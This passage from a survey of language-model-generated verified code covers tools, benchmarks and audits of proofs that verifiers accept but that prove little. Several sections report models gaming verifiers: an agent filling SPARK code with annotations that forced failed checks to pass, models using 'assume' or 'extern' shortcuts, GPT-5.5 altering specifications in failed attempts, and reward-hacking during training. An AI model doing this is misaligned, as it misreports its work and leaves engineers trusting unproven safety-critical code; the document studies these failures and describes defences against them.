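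Engineers could close much of this gap by writing the important requirements as formal properties before the language model writes any code. FDR4 can compare a controller with a separate specification, and the Last Response Engine already has a published RoboChart model that could serve as one. Writing such properties takes expertise that Forge is meant to let developers do without, but developers could reuse each property in every round.

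All three proofs also depend on the translators, which include about 9,000 lines of scripts. The translators are deterministic, so the same Java always produces the same models, but Wei and colleagues state that they have not yet proved that the models mean the same as the Java. They describe Forge's output as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, explain in *The proof is in the spec* why it matters how a program is translated into a formal model. When a language model reads a program and writes the formal model, the result is the language model's interpretation, which may leave out an error path. With a mechanical translator like Forge's, developers who find a mistake in a rule can fix it for every program at once. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest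 a low-effort test called differential fuzzing, which runs the program and an executable version of its model on the same generated inputs and compares the results. For Forge, this could mean sending the same random events to the Java controller and its state machine. The test would expose some translation errors, but it would not prove that the two agree.

Forge has so far handled only controllers that react to events by changing mode. It doesn't support hybrid systems such as the braking car, so it couldn't prove the condition for safe acceleration. All three test systems appeared in earlier RoboChart work, and Forge's translator is tuned to that notation.

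### C functions with contracts

*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) presents a tool of the same name from researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the truck maker Scania. A person writes a contract, and the tool then generates C code from it. This approach uses neither an extracted model nor contracts taken from the code. The contract goes in a special comment above the function and gives the precondition, the postcondition and the memory that the function may change. Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, derives the proof obligations from the contract and the code and passes them to automatic provers. It also checks for errors such as integer overflow.

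VeCoGen prompts a language model for ten programs at a time. If none passes, it sends the model one of those that did best on a set of tests, along with the compiler's or verifier's messages, and requests ten more. It stops after ten rounds of repair. On 15 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved nine at the first attempt and 13 after repair. GPT-4o solved 14 in total and Llama 3.1 70B solved all 15.

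The experiment's comparisons help separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 12 of the 15 problems when it wrote 100 programs for each, with no repair. In another version, it saw only the English description and learned only that its code had failed to verify. It went from solving ten problems to solving 13, the same final total as with the verifier's messages, but took about 46% longer than with them. With 15 problems, a difference of one or two could be chance, but the results give little reason to think that detailed feedback was essential for these tasks.

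Each task was a single function without loops, with a reference solution of at most 20 lines. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues left loops out because loop invariants usually need manual work. They point out that car software also restricts loops, but acknowledge that the problems are not safety-critical code. Even for these simple tasks, the contracts were longer than the programs, with a median length of 25 lines compared with nine. Formal-methods specialists wrote the contracts by hand, and the team selected only problems that a specialist could specify within three hours.

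### A model checker for timed systems

Some faults depend on timing, such as a gripper that lets go too early. Uppaal, a long-established model checker, checks for these using timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects Uppaal to a language model. The user describes a system or opens an existing Uppaal model. The language model edits the Uppaal model and writes properties for Uppaal to check, then explains any counterexample and suggests a repair.

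In one of seven case studies, Claude examined the controller of a conveyor belt on which a piston must push off black boxes and leave red ones. A black box passes the sensor 9 time units after it enters the belt, and the piston can reach it between 81 and 90 units after it enters. The controller resets a clock when the sensor detects the box and fires the piston when the clock reaches 75, which is 84 units after the box entered. But boxes can enter 10 units apart. If a second black box follows that closely, it resets the clock, and the piston doesn't fire until 94 units after the first box entered, when that box is out of reach.

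Claude flagged the single timer as a possible fault, Uppaal confirmed it, and Claude gave each black box its own timer. Restoring the single timer on purpose, to check that the properties were not vacuous, made Uppaal report violations again. The session took 17 minutes. A broken version like this tests whether a property can fail at all, which is a stronger test than Forge's search for the word "true". It would also expose some contracts derived from the code, because they would change along with it and might still pass.

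Uppaal also corrected Claude's predictions. In a study of network schedules, Claude calculated that a message would miss its deadline with probability 1/64. Repeated random runs of the model gave estimates of 2.7% to 3.8%, about twice as high. An exhaustive search then found a second combination of clock errors that caused a miss, so the correct figure was 2/64. In the same session, some of the random runs disagreed with the exhaustive results because Claude had made a mistake in the version of the model it wrote for those runs.

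Another case shows how a weak requirement can make a poor controller look good. Uppaal learned a controller for the outlet of a storm-water pond. The controller had to avoid overflow while keeping the water level high. On overflow alone, a controller that set the outlet at random did about as well as the learned one, but only because it kept the pond almost empty, with an average water level of 0.22 metres instead of 1.32.

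Dolog and colleagues call their conclusions judgements rather than measurements, because they ran each case only once and with one language model. They report large gains in productivity, including fixes for two long-standing bugs in a lane-change model that they had repeatedly failed to fix themselves. Like Forge, Uppaai proves properties of a model, but with Uppaai the language model often writes that model. Someone still has to judge whether the model resembles the real conveyor belt, and then write code that behaves like the model or have a tool generate the code.

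### SPARK and its vendor's claims

SPARK, a verification-aware subset of Ada, is already used in industry for critical software. Its prover works on the source code that engineers compile and ship. In an early academic experiment, *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) asked GPT-4o to add the annotations that existing SPARK programs needed for their proofs. GPT-4o produced correct annotations in 50.7% of the benchmark cases.

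Most of the newer reports come from AdaCore, the company that sells the SPARK tools, and no independent group has replicated their results. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) is the most informative because it describes a failure. An AdaCore product manager had a coding agent translate part of a C++ research system for drones into SPARK. The agent wrote about 1,000 lines that compiled, then corrected them by running the same tests on the C++ and SPARK versions. The manager then asked it to prove that the program had no run-time errors, such as overflows. The agent proved almost nothing and filled the code with annotations that made the tool accept the failed checks.

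The manager worked part-time with the agent for a couple of weeks to prove most of the code. Some loops were nested too deeply for the prover to handle. The agent had also copied general number types from the C++, which allowed values large enough to overflow. The proof became possible only after the agent worked out realistic ranges. Part of the proof relied on an assumption about the sine function that nobody had formally proved.

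The biggest obstacle was that the C++ contained bugs, which the agent had copied. When a sensor wasn't pointing at the ground, for instance, the program could calculate a negative width for the area the sensor covered. The tests that compared the two versions couldn't reveal this, because both gave the same wrong answer. The prover exposed it because the rules against run-time errors, unlike Forge's Dafny contracts, don't come from the program. According to AdaCore, a later agent with written advice from this project completed the proof automatically.

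In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026), AdaCore's chief product officer, describes giving an agent a seven-year-old SPARK program that was still correct but failed verification with the newest prover. The agent repaired the proofs in about an hour, which Ochem estimates would have taken a person several days. The program already contained its specification and most of the reasoning for its proofs, so the agent had much less to work out than it would for new code.

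AdaCore also describes navigation and control software for a small rover, written with an agent's help and proved to be free of run-time errors and to satisfy some functional properties. The rover ran only in the company's own simulator. In November 2026, the company announced GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs and links to the requirements. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* says that the product "proves every line", but a buyer can't judge that claim without knowing which properties it proves.

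### Java or a language built for proof

Before settling on Java, Wei and colleagues considered having the model write RoboChart directly and then generating C from it. They gave four reasons against this, some of which also apply to Dafny, Verus and SPARK.

Models have seen far more Java than RoboChart. Wei and colleagues estimate that there are hundreds of millions of public Java files but only a few hundred RoboChart files. They also worry that models have seen too little code in verification-aware languages, and cite low success rates in Dafny and Lean. But this shortage matters less as models improve. AdaCore's agent wrote good, idiomatic SPARK from the start. It didn't know how to arrange code so that the prover could handle it, and more Java in its training data wouldn't have helped.

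They also argue that a model can act on feedback about Java more easily than on feedback about a RoboChart diagram. Forge needs hand-written rules to turn an unfinished Isabelle proof into advice about Java. A verification-aware language needs no such translation because its error messages already point to a line of the program, which Ochem counts as one of SPARK's main advantages.

A generator that turned RoboChart into the final C code would need tool qualification, because a mistake in it could put a fault into the product. Forge's translators can't do that, because the Java goes into the product unchanged, but they can hide a fault by producing a model that doesn't contain it. SPARK proofs are about the program itself, so there is no such model to trust, though the compiler and prover must still be trusted. Dafny falls between Forge and SPARK, because its programs usually still need translating.

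The last reason is that existing systems contain a lot of old code, and new Java fits in with old Java. This is probably the best argument for staying with a familiar language, but doing so doesn't require an extracted model. Frama-C proves contracts about C code, and KeY, the verifier in Kodetzki and colleagues' experiment, proves them about Java code. A company can also replace one part at a time, as AdaCore did with a drone service that communicates with the rest of the system through messages. Rust may become another option, since AdaCore and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have begun working together on Verus for high-integrity systems (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*).

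AdaCore argues that with SPARK, engineers need to review only the public functions and their contracts carefully, and can skim the rest. This would save a lot of work, but it is safe only if the contracts cover everything that matters, such as whether a car stops in time.

An extracted model is more useful than a contract for properties that involve the whole controller. FDR4 can directly check that two controllers never wait for each other forever, which is hard to express in a contract on a single function. For the braking function, a team could use a contract in the source code to check the stopping distance and a model checker to check the changes between normal driving, warning and braking. With either method, someone would have to write down the stopping distance without copying it from the generated code.

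## Benchmark results for verified code

The experiments above used different tasks, models and budgets, so their success rates don't show which method is best. A benchmark gives many models the same tasks. For verified code, the score is usually the share of tasks for which the verifier accepts the model's answer. A score of 30% means that the model produced no verified program for 70% of the tasks, and the engineer knows which ones. As long as the specifications are right, a low score means more work for the engineer but doesn't make the accepted programs more likely to be faulty.

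### What the model has to write

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, collected the 189 Lean tasks of the Verina benchmark. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array of whole numbers. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
def removeElement_pre (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
  k < s.size

def removeElement_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
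  res.size = s.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → res[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, i < res.size → i ≥ k → res[i]! = s[i + 1]!)

def removeElement (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int :=
  s.eraseIdx! k

theorem removeElement_spec (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) :
    removeElement_pre s k → removeElement_post s k (removeElement s k) := by
  sorry
```

The precondition is that position k exists. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, with everything before position k unchanged and everything after it moved one place to the left. The program is a single call to a library function. The theorem states that the program meets its contract, and the word "sorry" marks the missing proof.

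Benchmarks leave out different parts of such an item:

- In proof generation, the model receives everything above and writes only the proof.
- In vericoding, a term from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, the model receives the contract and writes the program and the proof. It can choose a program that is easy to prove correct.
- In end-to-end generation, the model receives a description in ordinary language and writes the contract as well.

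End-to-end answers are the hardest to grade because a model could write only the first line of the postcondition, which would make the proof easy. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, that contract would accept [1, 2, 4, 4], although the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Verina therefore includes wrong results like this one, which a good contract must reject.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean compared

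Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications from older benchmarks, programming exercises and library documentation, and used language models to translate many of them between languages. They gave each of nine models five attempts at each task, or ten for arithmetic on very large numbers, and returned the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
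| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Large-number arithmetic (62 tasks), at least one model | 48% | 5% | 13% |

The best-known figures from this study, 82%, 44% and 27%, are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved. A team that uses one model should expect results closer to those in the third row.

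Part of the difference comes from the languages. Dafny's solver finds much of the proof by itself, and Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit. Verus also uses a solver, but it checks Rust code that uses fixed-size numbers. For example, one task is to add two binary numbers given as lists of digits. A Dafny program can convert both lists to whole numbers, add them and convert back. With Rust's ordinary integers, the same program would overflow on long lists, so Verus would reject it. Verus is also newer, so models have seen less of it. Lean leaves more of the proof to the model, but Bursuc and colleagues think the models did poorly there mostly because their Lean training was about mathematics, not programs. The models also saw the state of the proof only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it all the time.

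But the tasks differed too. The Lean versions of 603 tasks based on NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, relied on a new Lean feature for contracts. Of these, 7.6% were solved by at least one model, compared with 78% of the Dafny versions. Without the NumPy tasks, Lean's overall rate would be about 33%. The Lean specifications for the HumanEval tasks came from CLEVER, a separate benchmark whose designers tried to rule out trivial solutions. The solve rates for the HumanEval tasks were 8% in Lean and 93% in Dafny. The Lean total also leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, 42% of which were solved.

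Translation errors also affect the comparison. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak, many of them in Verus, and another 15% were poor translations. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reuses only three of the Lean subsets, with 423 tasks, chosen for their quality. The ranking of the languages probably reflects a real difference, but the size of the gaps doesn't mean much.

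The improvement over time is easier to interpret. *DafnyBench* introduced a proof-generation benchmark in 2024, when the largest similar collections had 66 and 153 programs. It now has 782 Dafny programs. The best model in June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of them. Bursuc and colleagues reported 96% in September 2025, but that figure again combines all their models. Their best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so the best single-model result rose by 21 points in just over a year.

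### The low scores of 2025

Proofs were much harder than programs in the Verina benchmark. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a good specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%. A model specialised in Lean proofs reached 11.2% on proofs. Up to 64 rounds of feedback from Lean raised the best proof rate to 20.1%.

For each of CLEVER's 161 problems, the model writes a specification without seeing the official one, proves that the two are equivalent, writes a program and proves that it meets the official specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the best systems in the original evaluation completed all four steps for one problem.

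*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) contains 154 end-to-end tasks from an annual competition that gives people 90 minutes for each challenge. Models had to use seven verification tools. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.6% of tasks at the first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of feedback. When models received part of a solution, the best result was 16%. A pass means only that the tool reported no errors. The models judged whether their own answers matched the task, so the share of useful answers may have been lower. VeriContest (2026) also requires both specifications and code, using competitive-programming problems in Rust.

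These benchmarks mostly consist of single functions or short algorithms. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on DafnyComp, a benchmark of 300 programs, each with two to five functions that have to work together. According to *Re:Form* (2025), the researchers chained single-function problems at random and had Claude 4 assemble each program. The models being tested had to write the specifications. The project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose* reports that 99% of the output was syntactically correct but only 7% passed verification.

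Chaining is difficult because methods that pass the verifier separately can fail together. Suppose one Dafny method corrects a radar reading by subtracting 0.5 metres, and another decides whether to brake and requires a gap that isn't negative. When the second method uses the first's result, Dafny relies only on the first's contract, not its code. A reading of 0.3 metres would give a gap of −0.2, so the verifier rejects the call. Someone has to either change the correction so that it never returns a negative gap, and state this in its contract, or require readings of at least 0.5 metres, which whatever supplies the reading must then guarantee. In a real system, contracts have to be compatible in this way at every boundary between functions, so DafnyComp's 7% was the most worrying of the 2025 results for control software.

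### How far the scores have risen

Breaking proofs into smaller parts accounted for much of the early progress. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to split a theorem into lemmas and then prove each lemma. The system gives a proposed split a score of zero if the lemmas don't imply the theorem or if random testing finds a counterexample to one of them. Otherwise, the score is roughly

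$$1 - \frac{\max_i d(L_i)}{d(G)}$$

where $d$ counts the logical and program operators in the theorem $G$ and in each lemma $L_i$. For a function that finds the one number that appears only once in a list, the theorem has 18 operators. Splitting it into lemmas with 7 and 8 gives a score of about 0.56. The model learned from this score during training, and the system also uses it to choose between splits.

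Goedel-Code-Prover proved 68.8% of the tasks in Verina, 54.0% in CLEVER and 62.3% in AlgoVeri, with the program supplied in every case. The best competing model proved 23.8% overall. The comparison favours the new system because its search could use more computation than the competitors' 128 separate attempts. But a second test also suggests that splitting theorems into parts helps. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of Verina when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro first split the theorems for it.

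By November 2026, Verina's proof task was essentially solved. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, describe a public proving service that runs an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without any special training. It proved 188 of the 189 Verina theorems and showed that the last was false as stated, because it lacked a precondition. The average cost was about six cents per task at list prices, including failed attempts. (Goedel-Code-Prover's random tests had refuted 23 Verina theorems. The same statement can't be both provable and false, so the two teams probably used different versions of some tasks.)

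Eureka also solved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks, writing the programs as well as the proofs, while the best *P³* agent solved 48%. Eureka had no time limit and could restart from saved work. Unlike the *P³* agent, it also didn't have to follow instructions about the algorithm or its running time, so some of its programs may be impractically slow.

Eureka's third result is closer to industrial practice. Eureka proved 585 of 600 proof obligations taken from existing verification projects and refuted nine, for about ten cents each. At that price, proving the roughly 3,900 obligations left to people in ClearSy's typical train pilot would cost less than $400, if they were no harder and someone could translate them into Lean.

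CLEVER's official score has risen less. Sosso and colleagues tried three coding agents, and the best completed 59 of the 161 problems. Much of the shortfall is due to errors in the benchmark. The team found errors in 80 of the official specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all their findings. Of the problems without such errors, the agents solved 75% to 96%. The errors also make Lean's 8% on the HumanEval tasks in the vericoding benchmark hard to interpret, because those tasks used the same specifications.

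### Whole repositories

Proofs for larger programs have improved as well. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) uses proof tasks from real systems written in Rust. Success rates ranged from 17% with o4-mini to 94% with the strongest model. On tasks whose original proofs needed extra lemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 92% to 87%. However, the models were given the program and its specification.

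*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications of 43 repositories and asked them to write all the code and proofs. The repositories include smart contracts, distributed systems and data structures, which the researchers rewrote in Lean from Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq. There are 2,705 specifications, an average of 63 per repository. A simple one, from a banking example, is that a newly created account has a balance of zero. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications. Each agent had 90 minutes.

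| Agent | Repositories solved, code and proof | Repositories solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. If each proof had succeeded independently at that rate, the agent would have completed an average-sized repository about once in 5,000 tries. It completed 27 of 43, so its failures were concentrated in certain repositories. Ye and colleagues also found, by inspecting the failures, that the unproved specifications usually formed a group that depended on a few invariants the agent had missed. Nine of the agent's 16 unfinished repositories still had more than ten specifications to prove. For ten repositories, no agent proved every specification in either version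 of the task.

Agents that finished a repository built a shared library of lemmas, which made up about three quarters of the proof text. In the other agents' code-and-proof runs, specifications that needed no lemma passed 84% of the time, compared with 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more lemmas.

In Vero, involving several functions or modules did not by itself make a specification much harder to prove. Calling the same function repeatedly raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points, and properties of the whole output, such as that it accounts for every relevant input, failed 47% of the time. Vero's agents received the specifications, whereas DafnyComp's models had to write them, so the Vero results don't show whether current models can write good contracts for the boundaries between functions.

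Having to write the code sometimes made the task easier. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, as P³ did with the red-black tree. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. In other cases, a change to the code broke proofs elsewhere in the repository. For 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, the grader rejected its answer as cheating.

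More time would probably help some agents, since both Claude models were still adding proofs at the end. But GPT-5.5 had solved 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes.

### When the program changes

Engineers keep changing the software in trains, aircraft and industrial plant over decades of service. Even refactoring, which reorganises a program without changing what it does, can break a proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They made 458 small edits to Verina programs, proved in Lean that each edited program gave the same results as the original, and then checked the old proof against the edited program.

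| Edit | Human-written proofs that survived | Model-written proofs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Swap two operands, such as $a + b$ to $b + a$ | 18% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a condition and its branches | 67% | 88–100% |

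A proof often begins by replacing a function's name with its definition. If the definition has moved into a helper function, this step produces only the helper's name, and the next step fails. Adding the helper's name to the proof repaired 109 of the 139 failures that Mandiga and Li could try to fix this way. Some model-written proofs explicitly stated that the function equals its original formula. These proofs still worked after the definition moved into a helper, but failed when an edit changed the formula.

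The model-written proofs did better than the human ones, but the comparison is narrow. Three specialised models produced them, and none proved more than 17% of the Verina tasks. The human proofs cover only 46 of the simplest programs and were written to check the benchmark rather than to last.

A broken proof isn't dangerous in itself, because the verifier rejects it and nobody can mistake the new program for a verified one. But the program has to be proved again. For a short function, this may now cost only cents, but in a repository with a shared library of lemmas, one change could break many proofs. Changes to the tools can also make repairs necessary. Ganguly and colleagues had to edit two benchmarks from the same year to compile them in a newer version of Lean, and Ochem's seven-year-old SPARK program needed repairs for a newer prover. Teams with long-lived software therefore have to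 plan to repeat their proofs or keep the old tools working.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most safety-critical code is not in Lean, and there is little verified C code to test models on. For *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) searched 25.7 million C files and found only 2,958 with contracts in the notation that Frama-C uses. Of the 1,180 that needed no outside code, 292 passed verification unchanged. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash repaired 177 of the 888 that failed. From these files, the team extracted 506 functions that have contracts and don't call other functions. One swaps the values of two variables, and its contract requires both memory addresses to be valid. These pairs of functions and contracts could be used in a benchmark, but the team didn't test any models on them.

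The CASP paper describes CASP as uncontaminated for models trained before its publication in June 2025. This is doubtful because the functions come from The Stack, a public collection of source code that developers use to train language models. A model may have been trained on both a function and its contract. Verina has been public since 2025, and Mandiga and Li acknowledge that the models they tested may have been trained on its tasks or proofs. Such exposure could also have raised Eureka's score. Contamination is less likely for Vero because no Lean proofs for its repositories were public, though a model might have been trained on the original Dafny or Coq proofs and adapt them.

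The tasks are also very different from control software. The median Verina program has nine lines and the longest has 38, and Bursuc and colleagues' tasks typically need fewer than 100. Most items take an input, compute a result and stop, whereas a braking controller reads noisy sensors, has to respond within milliseconds and shares a processor with other programs. Proving Verina's theorems doesn't require reasoning about how far a car travels before the controller's next decision. Vero has larger programs, but Ye and colleagues left out concurrent protocols and those that depend on the order of events over time, because they were hard to translate into Lean at a moderate size.

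## Audits of what accepted proofs establish

A benchmark counts a task as solved when the verifier accepts the answer, but verifiers also accept some useless programs. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example much like this Dafny method, which should return the largest number in a list:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
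}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition requires only a non-negative result.

An engineer who receives an accepted proof therefore has three questions to ask:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification that people intended the program to meet?
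3. Does that specification say what people wanted?

For the method above, the answers are yes, yes and no. Suppose someone corrects MaxCorrect to require that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it, but the method's own postcondition is only "result >= 0". The answers become yes, no and yes. Dafny still accepts the method because nothing connects it to the corrected definition.

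### Accepted programs with no postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues reran the method of Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 with the original example prompt and generated ten programs for each task in three benchmarks of short Python problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
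| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that refer to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Generated programs that passed the benchmark's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that Dafny accepted, only 86 had a postcondition. Dafny did not check that the others gave the right answer. Most of these were still correct, but the evidence for this is the HumanEval tests, which 94% of them passed, rather than the proofs. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92% of the programs, but only 55% passed the tests.

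The fourth row of the table comes from an automatic check that Vempaty and colleagues propose. Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be a method's postconditions and $S$ the file that contains its specification. $\mathrm{Preds}(S)$ is the set of predicates and functions that $S$ defines, and $\mathrm{Ids}(E_i)$ is the set of names that appear in $E_i$. The check accepts the method if

$$n \geq 1 \;\wedge\; \exists i\; \exists p \in \mathrm{Preds}(S):\; p \in \mathrm{Ids}(E_i)$$

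The check requires at least one of the method's postconditions to mention something that the specification defines. It takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only reads the program's text. It rejects a Max method whose only postcondition is "result >= 0". But it accepts one whose postcondition refers to a MaxCorrect that is too weak, and it would reject one that spelled out the correct requirement without using that name. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of error can occur.

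The 1.9% figure is therefore less informative than the 5.3% figure. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula did not ask the model to keep its specification in a separate file, so a useful postcondition written directly into the method would count as a failure. A missing postcondition is a gap under any convention, but the example in their prompt has none, so the model was following instructions. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the method itself. They also tested only one model, and a prompt that asked for postconditions might give very different results.

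### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues also audited their own pipeline, VCG. Separate agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, plan the program, write the Dafny specification, write the code and work on the proof. VCG runs the check above inside its repair loop, so every component it labels as verified refers to its specification. The check was a late addition, and Emergence AI's *VCG*, the developers' description of the Python version, reports that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted in an earlier audit did not pass it.

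For the audit, VCG generated Rust programs, and a program counted as fully verified only if every component had an accepted proof. On 208 simple programming tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed the hidden tests. On the other tasks, LeetCode problems from the Rust benchmark *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

A test can fail for reasons other than a bad specification. The translation from Dafny to Rust could contain a mistake, verified components could fit together badly, the program could run out of time, or the test itself could be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause.

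Passing tests doesn't guarantee a good specification either. Of the 1,316 fully verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535, or 41%, also had a specification that met VeriContest's standard. This figure somewhat understates the share of good specifications, because the standard rejects preconditions that allow more inputs than the reference specification does, even though a proof that covers more inputs is no less safe. Still, the figure suggests that many correct programs came with a proof of something other than the requirement.

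In the *AxDafny* experiments, the model received fixed specifications that people had reviewed, and wrote only the code and the proof. Dafny accepted 127 programs for easy and medium competition problems. When the researchers compiled them to Python and ran the original tests, 38 passed, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none failed with a wrong answer. This fits the idea that VCG's wrong answers came largely from its specifications, but the 89 unfinished programs weaken the evidence because they might have given wrong answers if they had kept running.

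Emergence AI reaches the same conclusion about the Python version, whose test pass rate was 14 to 16 percentage points lower than when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Python directly. The company attributes this mainly to specifications that drifted from the requirements. It adds that the model had probably seen some of the benchmark answers during training, which would help more when it wrote Python directly.

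### Ways to satisfy a verifier without proving the requirement

The simplest way to get an empty proof is to write a weak postcondition. A precondition that no input can meet also produces one, because the verifier can then prove anything. Tolmach and Klaus cite a case from the FaithformBench benchmark in which a model had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false statement became provable.

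Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, use the verifier itself to look for empty contracts. For a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$, they ask Verus to prove

$$P \equiv \text{false} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \equiv \text{true}$$

If either proof succeeds, the contract is empty. But this check catches only the extreme cases. The postcondition "result >= 0" passes the check because it is not always true. A precondition that allows only the list [0], for which returning 0 happens to be right, also passes.

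Verification languages also have commands that make the verifier accept something unchecked. In Dafny, "assume" and the "axiom" attribute introduce facts without proof, "verify false" switches off checking for part of a program, and "extern" marks code that Dafny can't inspect. Engineers need some of these because a braking controller, for instance, has to read its sensors through code that isn't written in Dafny. But a language model can use them to get a proof accepted, and Emergence AI found that its model did so. AxDafny searches the text for all four and returns the offending lines to the model. Xie and colleagues run Verus with an option that forbids similar shortcuts. In a safety-critical project, a total ban may be impractical, so engineers would have to review every exception and count it as part of the trusted base.

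A model can also change the task. Xie and colleagues gave models a specification and a program and asked only for the proof. GPT-5.5 altered the specification or the code in 36% of its failed attempts. AxDafny guards against this by requiring every original precondition and postcondition to appear in the new file. The rule allows additions, so a model could still add the precondition "false". A second language model therefore reads each accepted file and looks for tricks that the automatic checks miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

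Training on a verifier's results can make these habits worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a model received a reward whenever Dafny accepted its program. Some of the training tasks had specifications that were too weak, and others contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model soon produced short, repetitive programs that exploited both flaws. The verifier worked correctly, and the researchers concluded they had to filter the tasks.

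*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for "ensures true", "requires false" or any use of "assume". Without this rule, an empty specification that passes can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *ExVerus* (2026) found a similar problem in a dataset translated from Dafny to Verus, where many programs had contracts that were trivial to satisfy. It used a language model to judge each program five times and kept 67 by majority vote.

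### Testing a contract on wrong answers

Xie and colleagues tested specifications on wrong answers, as Verina does. They automated the test with Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a program that can run on examples. For the input [5, 3, 7], the postcondition "result >= 0" would fail the test because it accepts the wrong answer, 0, as well as the correct one, 7.

Good tests need plausible wrong answers, and VeriContest has a median of 2,610 per problem. Some came from faulty variants of the correct program that a language model wrote with typical mistakes, such as an off-by-one error. Others came from automatic edits to the program, such as swapped operators, and the rest from direct changes to the correct output.

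Post2Exe found 60 weak postconditions that human reviewers had missed in the benchmark's own reference specifications. One belonged to a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted answers such as [−9, −8]. In total, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of 1,006 specifications. Human review was still necessary because Post2Exe could not convert 152 of the postconditions. Two reviewers read each of those, disagreed at first on 21, and eventually found 13 that were too weak.

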